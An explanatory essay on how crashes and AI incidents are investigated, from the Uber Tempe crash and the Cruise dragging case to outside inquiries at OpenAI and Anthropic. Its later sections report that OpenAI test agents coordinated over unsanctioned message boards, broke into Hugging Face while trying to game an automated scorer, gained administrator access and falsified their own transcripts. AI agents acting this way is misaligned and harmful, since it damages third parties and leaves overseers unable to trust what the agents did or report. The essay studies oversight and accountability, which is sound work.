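On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's final report, adopted in November 2019, presents what Vasquez told investigators alongside several other records.

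| Question | The driver's account | The records |
|---|---|---|
| Where was her own phone? | In her purse. | Video from inside the car showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip. |
| Was she using it? | She said she had put it away before driving. | Her account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. |
| What was she doing just before the crash? | Using the tablet that showed what the driving system was doing. | She had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. She was looking toward the bottom of the console until about a second before impact. |

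Here the records corrected the witness. If investigators had relied on her account, they might have recommended a less distracting tablet.

The system data also revealed faults that the driver could not have seen from her seat. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the history of her movements, so it could not predict where she was going. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm. It did not alert the driver until 0.2 seconds before impact.

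In interviews, Vasquez and other drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving. Uber had trained them to watch for jaywalkers but had not designed its software to account for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

Much of the report concerns how Uber supervised its drivers. In the autumn of 2017 the company went from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had already trained to work in a pair. She completed the Tempe route 73 times with the software driving. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Over about ten months it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash.

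The Board found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's distraction by her phone, which kept her from watching the road. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced these failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

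### The manager's warning

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed a warning to the head of the self-driving division, other executives and company lawyers. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and called for a culture "rooted in safety" (Fortune, 2018). He also wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

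Uber's own records are less alarming. They list 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the fatal one, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Both accounts may be accurate, because Uber's list covers only cars driving in autonomous mode, while Miller may also have counted damage from manual driving or scrapes that never became official incidents. An investigator who had only the list would not know to ask about the discrepancy.

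Miller left Uber that month, so a list of current employees made in April would not have included him. The public learned of his email only in December, when the news site The Information published it. An investigator can reduce the risk of missing such a witness by asking for the names of everyone who left the team in the previous six months and any warnings they sent.

### Only the driver faced charges

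In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case against her was serious. Uber was paying her to watch the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. Police had the streaming records and the video, so prosecutors didn't need her NTSB interview to bring the case, and the interview was not the reason she went to court.

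Still, the outcome gives the next safety driver a good reason not to talk. The NTSB found fault with both the driver and the company, but only the driver was convicted. Uber suspended her after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation two months later. The NTSB could not promise that prosecutors would ignore what she said, and her mistaken account of the phone became part of a public report. A careful lawyer would probably advise a driver in her position to say nothing, as the lawyers for most of the Upper Big Branch officials seem to have done. Investigators would then lose useful testimony, including what drivers knew about jaywalkers.

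Uber later brought back the second person in the car. It also introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee in the division ask for testing to be suspended for safety reasons. Miller could have used this process if it had existed in March 2018.

### Why the NTSB removed Tesla

On March 23, 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The NTSB made Tesla a party to its investigation because the company had built the car and could supply qualified technical staff.

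Tesla soon released crash data without permission. On April 6 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, explained the rules by phone to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and said the agency typically removes parties that break them. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party to the investigation. About four days later Tesla issued another statement. In an April 12 letter to Musk, the NTSB (2018) called this statement incomplete and analytical, said it speculated about the cause, and confirmed that Tesla was no longer a party.

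The statement shows why such a rule matters to witnesses. Huang's family had said that he complained about Autopilot's performance at that spot, which was evidence of a possible fault. Within weeks of his death, Tesla cited their account to argue that he knew the system was unreliable there and that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention. Other families might reasonably withhold such a detail if it could be used to blame the person who died.

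Tesla disputed what had happened, saying that it had withdrawn. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, describes this as an attempt to pre-empt its removal. The company accused the NTSB of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety" and said it would complain to Congress (Fortune, 2018). Its complaint was partly fair, because the NTSB took almost two years to finish the case, and a manufacturer may have something urgent to tell people driving the same car. But Tesla could have asked the NTSB to approve a safety notice, and it didn't need to say whose fault the crash was.

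Tesla lost its inside view of the investigation when it lost party status. The NTSB still expected it to answer requests for data, according to the agency's statement in AutoConnectedCar's *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (2018). Tesla also remained a party to two other NTSB investigations of its cars. Removal is therefore a fairly mild penalty, and a company that values its public image more than party status may decide to accept it.

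### What the party system gains and concedes

The Tempe investigation relied heavily on Uber's help. The company supplied data from the whole trip and, when investigators asked, a playback of what the sensors had detected. Without help from the people who built the software, outsiders would have struggled to work out why it kept reclassifying Herzberg. Uber's participation also sped up safety changes. NTSB investigators told Uber about safety problems as they found them, and Uber had changed its braking, staffing and supervision by December 2018, eleven months before the final report.

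The same arrangement let companies with a stake in the outcome produce some of the evidence. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own automatic braking would have performed if Uber had not switched it off. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. Uber simulated its improved software and reported that it would have prevented the crash. Either result may be right, but each favored the company that produced it. The NTSB attributed both simulations to the companies and stated Volvo's assumption. It also compared Uber's recordings with data from Volvo's separate control modules, which agreed on how the car had moved. Investigators of AI incidents could look for a similar second source, such as a cloud provider's logs or a customer's copy of the outputs.

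The parties to the Tempe investigation were Uber's self-driving division, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. No organisation represented the safety drivers. A pilots' union often takes part in airline accident investigations and can object if the evidence against a pilot seems weak. The rules exclude anyone who represents claimants, so Herzberg's family could not send a lawyer, while the company they might sue had experts taking part. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, warned in 1999 that parties that expect to be sued have a conflict of interest.

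NTSB interviews may also be less candid because party experts can sit in on them. The hypothetical operator might have to describe the contractor's response-time targets in front of the people who set them. The miners' union objected to much the same arrangement at Upper Big Branch.

In AI incidents, the developer's knowledge is probably worth the influence it gains by taking part in the investigation, since few outsiders can explain how a company's unreleased system works. But an investigator can include the developer in the technical work and still interview the operator without anyone from the taxi company or the contractor in the room. The parties could read the transcript later and propose further questions. Workers should also be represented as a party, through a union or someone they elect.

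### Crash reports written by companies

NHTSA relies on a 2021 order that requires named companies to report certain crashes. It covers automated driving systems, such as the invented taxi's, and driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, which still need a human driver. The system must have been on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current rules:

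- A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems this also applies if a vehicle needed towing.
- Less serious crashes of automated driving systems go into a monthly report if they damaged property and the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle struck something, or no other vehicle was involved.
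- Near misses do not count. NHTSA considered comments on the order and decided that reports of events without any impact would add to the burden on companies.

NHTSA would never learn through this order about the operator's two earlier scares, when the car braked in time. But her account of the crash could start the five-day reporting period. A company has "notice" of a crash once it receives information about it from any source in any form, including a spoken remark, whether or not it has verified the facts. The five days therefore began that night if she told the taxi company then.

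The operator would probably have no part in writing the crash report. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time: one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. The engineer is free to call the operator, but the estimate includes no time for her to answer. NHTSA can't interview everyone either, because it expects 9,574 reports and updates a year from about 110 companies. It describes the reports as an early warning that helps it choose which crashes to investigate.

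That warning sometimes comes late. In September 2025 NHTSA (2025) told Tesla that it was auditing the company because numerous crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. An investigator who called witnesses the day such a report arrived would still have been asking them about a crash months earlier.

### What Cruise left out

The biggest weakness of company reports is that the company decides what to mention. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her. Cruise later explained that the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

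By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to software engineer Luu's summary of a later report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise planned to inform regulators by playing them the full video. Only part of the 45-second recording got through, which Cruise blamed on "internet connectivity issues", according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Employees who knew about the dragging had not told the colleagues who would brief regulators. Some of those colleagues learned of it while watching the video with state and federal officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise's first written report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

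Over a hundred people at the company knew this, and a regulator who had asked to speak to any of them directly could have learned it on the first day. Instead, the regulators dealt with a small group of company representatives, some of whom knew less than the people they represented.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The company then paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior executives left, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and messages and interviewed 88 current and former employees. A company can usually claim privilege over such work, but a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission directed Cruise to file the firm's report with a proposed settlement, and Cruise (2024) notified the commission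 that it had released the report publicly.

The law firm severely criticised Cruise's dealings with regulators but did not find that the company had set out to deceive them. Luu notes that the firm did not interview the regulators, and that some employees and contractors were unavailable for personal reasons or because Cruise had laid them off. The firm did not consider those missing interviews important. It may have been right, but it is hard to be sure what those people would have said. Companies often cut staff after a disaster, so investigators should get witnesses' contact details before layoffs begin.

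The penalties came later and totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of Cruise's size. In 2024 the California commission fined Cruise $112,500. Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. Losing its permits surely hurt the company far more, which suggests that the power to suspend a service encourages honest reporting more than the fines do.

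### What disappears when companies redact their narratives

The most informative part of an NHTSA crash report is usually the narrative, a short description of what happened. The agency publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold a few fields, including the narrative, as confidential business information. NHTSA still sees the full text, but the public, state officials and local police do not. Witnesses to the crash, who might notice a mistake in the narrative, do not see it either.

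For most of a year, Tesla was the only company that withheld every crash narrative about its automated vehicles. It then released all 17 narratives from its robotaxi service in Austin, covering July 2025 to March 2026. Some of the evidence it had withheld was in its favour. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* found that many of the crashes were plainly not the car's fault, for instance when another driver ran into a stopped Tesla at a red light.

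It had also hidden that a remote operator was driving during two of the crashes. In July 2025 a safety monitor, an employee riding in the car, asked for help because the car would not move. The remote operator took over, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that neither car had passengers. Before the release, readers could have mistakenly counted both crashes as failures of the driving software.

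Tesla still withholds almost all its narratives of driver-assistance crashes, which are far more numerous. By October 2026 it had filed nearly 4,000 reports of such crashes, about 85% of the industry's total, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of them. It usually also withheld the software version and whether the car was on a road where Tesla had approved the system's use. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted practically none of their narratives.

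Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, but its method is easy to follow. It matches the time, town and vehicle in a redacted report to a fatal crash in the local news. By mid-October it had identified nine crashes that earlier coverage had described without mentioning driver assistance. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Tesla that had stopped in a live highway lane, and state troopers said they could not explain why it was there. Tesla reported to NHTSA that driver assistance was on. This doesn't prove that the system stopped the car, but it gives the troopers reason to ask whether it did.

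Companies do have some information to protect. Tesla argues that competitors could use the reports to judge its progress, and a detailed narrative might reveal how a system makes decisions. But a description of a car hitting a fence reveals very little, as the other companies' reports show. NHTSA says it will keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would be a good time to stop companies from withholding the whole narrative. NHTSA could also use the form to ask whether the person operating, monitoring or assisting the vehicle has given an account and on what date.

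### Remote operators and safety monitors in 2026

The released Tesla narratives describe what the remote operator did but not why. They omit what the operator could see, whether the image was delayed and how long the operator had been on shift. A safety monitor was in the car in all 17 crashes, so Tesla has a witness to each who could answer other questions, such as whether the car felt out of control and whether there was time to stop it.

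Waymo's cars usually carry only passengers, so the company's witness to a crash may be a remote agent, who is harder to reach. The NTSB's preliminary report on the Austin school bus incident established what Waymo's agent answered and where the agent was working, which is more than a typical crash report contains. The NTSB can also subpoena the agent, but some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where a US subpoena would be difficult to enforce. A regulator could address this in advance by requiring companies, as a condition of their permits, to make remote staff available for interview, wherever they work and whoever employs them.

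There is little public information about how often NHTSA or the NTSB interviews remote staff. In early 2026, several companies described their remote staff to a senator in general terms. A company can do this without letting an investigator speak to any of those staff.

Crash reports also leave out data labellers. According to a letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026), former Tesla labellers repeatedly saw dangerous failures in videos from the company's cars, including a car that hit a concrete wall and cars that nearly struck children. These selected accounts can't show how common such failures are. But the near misses would not appear in NHTSA's data, and the labellers could tell an investigator which videos to request.

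### Britain's new inspectors

Britain plans to have specialist inspectors investigate incidents involving vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role and sets out the inspectors' powers. They are to investigate safety and recommend improvements, without assigning blame. They could therefore examine a pattern such as the late camera images without having to show that anyone had broken the law.

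Public investigators have little to investigate yet. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the Automated Vehicles Act, including its system for authorising vehicles, to take full effect in the second half of 2027. The government is still working out the details. In December 2025 the Department for Transport issued a call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, which includes a section on incident investigation and closed on March 5, 2026, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). In June, Lightwood (2026) updated Parliament on the Act and opened another consultation, this one on how safe the vehicles must be, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

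For a remote operator, the important details are whether her employer can attend the interview and whether the police can obtain her statement. Air-accident investigators already work under international rules that protect witness statements, and the government could draw on those rules. A promise not to assign blame would not be enough, because the NTSB doesn't assign blame or liability either, and Vasquez was still prosecuted.

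## Outside investigators inside AI companies

Outside researchers can't issue subpoenas as the NTSB can, so they usually need an AI company's permission to question its staff, and the company sets the terms. The most detailed public example came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI invited in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. About five weeks after the two groups published their report, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact.

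### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

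### What METR asked for and what it got

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. It wanted AI companies to track such incidents and independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the root cause, which might lie in a particular round of training, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would address it. METR thought this could take weeks or months, though a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

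The next day METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on a narrower inquiry.

| METR's proposal | The OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between July 29 and August 16 |
| Run every model involved | The team could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model that supplied about 95% |
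| See complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
| Interview staff | Conversations "in some depth" with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood, who was working under contract to METR. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, June 26 to July 13. METR and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question could shift some blame away from OpenAI, but it was fair, because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

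Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to fix.

METR took no payment, which is its standard policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data, which METR estimates was worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI justified the dates by noting that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. Those dates suit an inquiry limited to the Hugging Face attack. But according to OpenAI's conference presentation, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. Similarly, if the company in the taxi crash gave investigators only the records from that evening, the inquiry would not cover the operator's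 two earlier scares.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on September 9, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. The agreed period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later, so the complaint about the data is fair. The office added that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. It asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, and gave the company until September 24 to answer.

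OpenAI did become more generous as the inquiry went on. The original plan was a single two-day visit. In its early drafts, the team pointed out gaps, and the company responded by inviting them back twice and supplying more data.

### What the team asked OpenAI's staff

The team asked to speak to researchers who were investigating the incident. It wanted to know what they thought of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and how OpenAI had put together the data.

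On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts. Nobody could have learned from these alone how OpenAI had picked them, but OpenAI explained during the second visit that it had searched for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A set chosen that way would overrepresent the agents that attacked, and might leave out those that read the messages and did something else. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The team already had some of them.

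Staff also volunteered information outside the seven questions. Several researchers said that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. One noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many of them accepted assignments from one another. The team could not investigate this possible root cause because it was out of scope.

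The nine researchers were useful witnesses, but people who investigate an incident afterwards may not be those who launched the tests or handled the alerts that week. The team's scope did not include finding out why OpenAI took at least a week to recognise its own agents, or whether an employee had raised an earlier alarm. At least one employee seems to have had relevant information, since Senator Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI staffer who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

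Wijk and colleagues describe the researchers they met as forthcoming and collaborative. In their section on process, they do not say whether managers or lawyers sat in on the conversations, or what OpenAI had told its staff they could discuss. They identify the speakers only as researchers, but with only nine of them, colleagues could probably guess who said what.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

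A company still needs witnesses even when it has a written record of what its agents did and "thought", because agents can falsify that record. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts. They believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the exercise in the permitted way, so they developed methods to make the transcripts misrepresent what they had done. At least 96 transcripts contain clear signs of this.

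The team found only small, obvious falsifications, all of them tests of the technique. It looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out, because a successful falsification would be hard to see. Agents could also have altered the main archive of messages, because by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it, they had gained enough control of the system where it was stored. The investigators thought it unlikely that any had materially altered it.

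No employee watched 1,200 agents at work, so a witness could not say from memory whether a particular line in the transcripts was false. But staff could say who had copied the data and when, what the search had left out, and which alerts people had seen and dismissed. The investigators also had to take OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, and that assurance was itself a form of testimony.

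The three investigators also had far more data than they could read in six days. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). They used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, although agents running the same model had joined the attack. It missed data and often took an agent's side uncritically. In one case it described an agent's conduct without stating explicitly that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. The team saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but thought they might not have noticed if it had. By comparison, three people can easily read the notes of nine interviews in full and discuss them.

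### What the redaction statement covers

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It could remove any other information that was not already public. The report begins with a one-sentence statement that, apart from what the text notes, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

This shows readers roughly where information is missing. The report notes, for example, that OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The company also limited direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to thirty snippets, compared with more than a hundred in the private version OpenAI received. The investigators paraphrased other snippets and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) carried a nearly identical statement about the material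 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided.

The statement covers only removed information, and the investigators judged the importance of that information by their own conclusions, which concerned seven questions and a few weeks. It does not cover documents that OpenAI never showed them. It also does not cover the corrections they made, or their edits to the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, in response to other feedback from OpenAI.

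In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims. Their disclosure was honest, and few people who write such reports make one. But readers can't tell from the footnote which sentences would otherwise have been sharper. Wijk and colleagues could have shown this by recording each change OpenAI requested and their response, then publishing the list once the sensitive details were out of date.

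### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the inquiry. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

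A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each case was different:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in a conversation and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says that the company was still developing its policies while the inquiry was going on, and that he made every effort to follow them as they then stood.
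- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable by people. He said he had coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before he shared anything. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
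- Wang said the reason she was given concerned an executive's email account. OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a less readable design for AI models, which they said had damaged their work. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

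OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

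The two accounts are hard to reconcile, at least in Korbak's case, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that might settle the matter. It has not said what information he shared, with whom, or which policy this broke, and it is unclear whether that policy existed when he was dealing with METR. He may have sent METR something that no reasonable company would allow, or he may have answered a question that his managers later wished he hadn't. His account of what OpenAI told him is public, but nobody has published a written record of the conversation.

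Employers have to be able to act when staff mishandle confidential information, including staff who work on safety. OpenAI may also have good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. But the next person a company asks to be the contact for an outside inquiry will know that one such contact lost his job, and can't tell from the public record what he should have done differently. A cautious contact would answer only the exact question and put everything through the legal department. With that approach, METR would probably not have received remarks such as the one about agents trained to collaborate.

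Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have already made former colleagues afraid to speak. The claim is plausible, but Korbak and colleagues had just lost their jobs when they made it, and nobody has measured the effect. Such fear can't have influenced the August report, because all the interviews took place before the dismissals. Its effect on the next inquiry may be hard to separate from that of litigation. In November California sued OpenAI over the attack, and the company's lawyers may now want more control over what staff say. METR has no legal power to protect anyone who talks to it, so an employee who wants more protection than a company's goodwill would have to rely on whistleblower law.

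### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also worked with Anthropic, though on reviews of risk rather than on a particular incident. On October 20 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

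The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring and no way to know it. The reviewers could usefully tell the public that the omitted examples made the monitoring look weaker, even though the examples themselves stayed private.

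Access for this review was more limited than at OpenAI, and Anthropic had more power over the result. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the document, without the wider access to information that Anthropic later gave METR. Anthropic chose the document's contents and could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It made no redactions, and after its comments the reviewers changed minor wording and some details of method but no conclusions.

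METR had begun that review before Anthropic widened its access. On October 15 the company announced that it had started giving six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It gave up any veto over their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news account *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

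The first results, published on November 5, were in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

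METR saw much more than before, but could publish little of the best evidence. This may be unavoidable, because outsiders see more commercially sensitive material as they get closer to a company's research. Redaction does more harm when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR says much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might interpret it differently if it were public.

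METR disagreed with its host, Anthropic, despite redaction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Can an invited investigator be independent?

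Many critics think inquiries like these shouldn't be called "independent". In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The commenter argued that OpenAI could remove material from the report, refuse to invite METR to the next inquiry, or stop giving METR free use of its models. OpenAI meanwhile got good publicity from an outside investigation. The commenter praised the investigators' work but blamed the company for the terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB gets, either granted voluntarily or required by law.

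SE Gyges (2026) makes a related case against embedding METR's staff in AI companies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges replies that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants them, whereas a bank can't revoke its supervisor's authority. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He argues that accounting rules would probably require an auditor with such ties to step aside.

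In the Hugging Face report, METR replies that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable and that OpenAI's openness set an excellent precedent. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail. Some LessWrong readers agreed that a limited outside report was much better than the company's report alone.

The report supports METR on this. Early accounts said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their exercises. The investigators concluded that most of the agents wanted to understand the scorer and were already confident they could produce the answers. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra said the agents went on coordinating even after they had the answers. A company that had only the early accounts might guard its answer keys more closely and do nothing about the impossible exercises.

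METR's need for access to future incidents is probably a greater threat to its independence than its free use of OpenAI's models. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so $400,000 of credits is a small part of its resources. But it can't buy access to the next incident, and its own footnote shows that it had this in mind. The social ties that Gyges describes matter more for the tone of a paragraph about OpenAI than for a count of agents or messages.

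"Invited" would be a better word than "independent" for this kind of inquiry. An invited investigator can often establish facts that the company has no reason to hide, and sometimes facts that embarrass it. The investigator is much less likely to learn about a failure the company wants to hide unless an employee is willing to point it out, so these inquiries depend heavily on employees like Korbak.

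In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that even a trusted evaluator is not enough. She thinks the science of measuring whether people might lose control of AI is too young for an auditor to check a company against settled standards. She wants the evidence itself to be public, because standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect. The Anthropic assessment six weeks later shows how far a company's interest in secrecy can get in the way. Her argument needs a limit for witnesses, because publishing an employee's interview could harm the employee's career, a risk that doesn't arise with a transcript of an AI agent's reasoning.

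### A checklist for access terms

An outside team has the most bargaining power before it agrees to come, when the company wants to be able to announce an investigation, so that is the time to settle these terms in writing. The company may refuse some, particularly access to an unreleased model, but the team can still go ahead if its report lists the refusals.

1. Scope. The company and the investigators agree on the first set of questions, but the investigators can add questions that the evidence raises. The dates run back to the first similar event that anyone at the company knows of. At OpenAI this would have let the team ask about the message boards in May.
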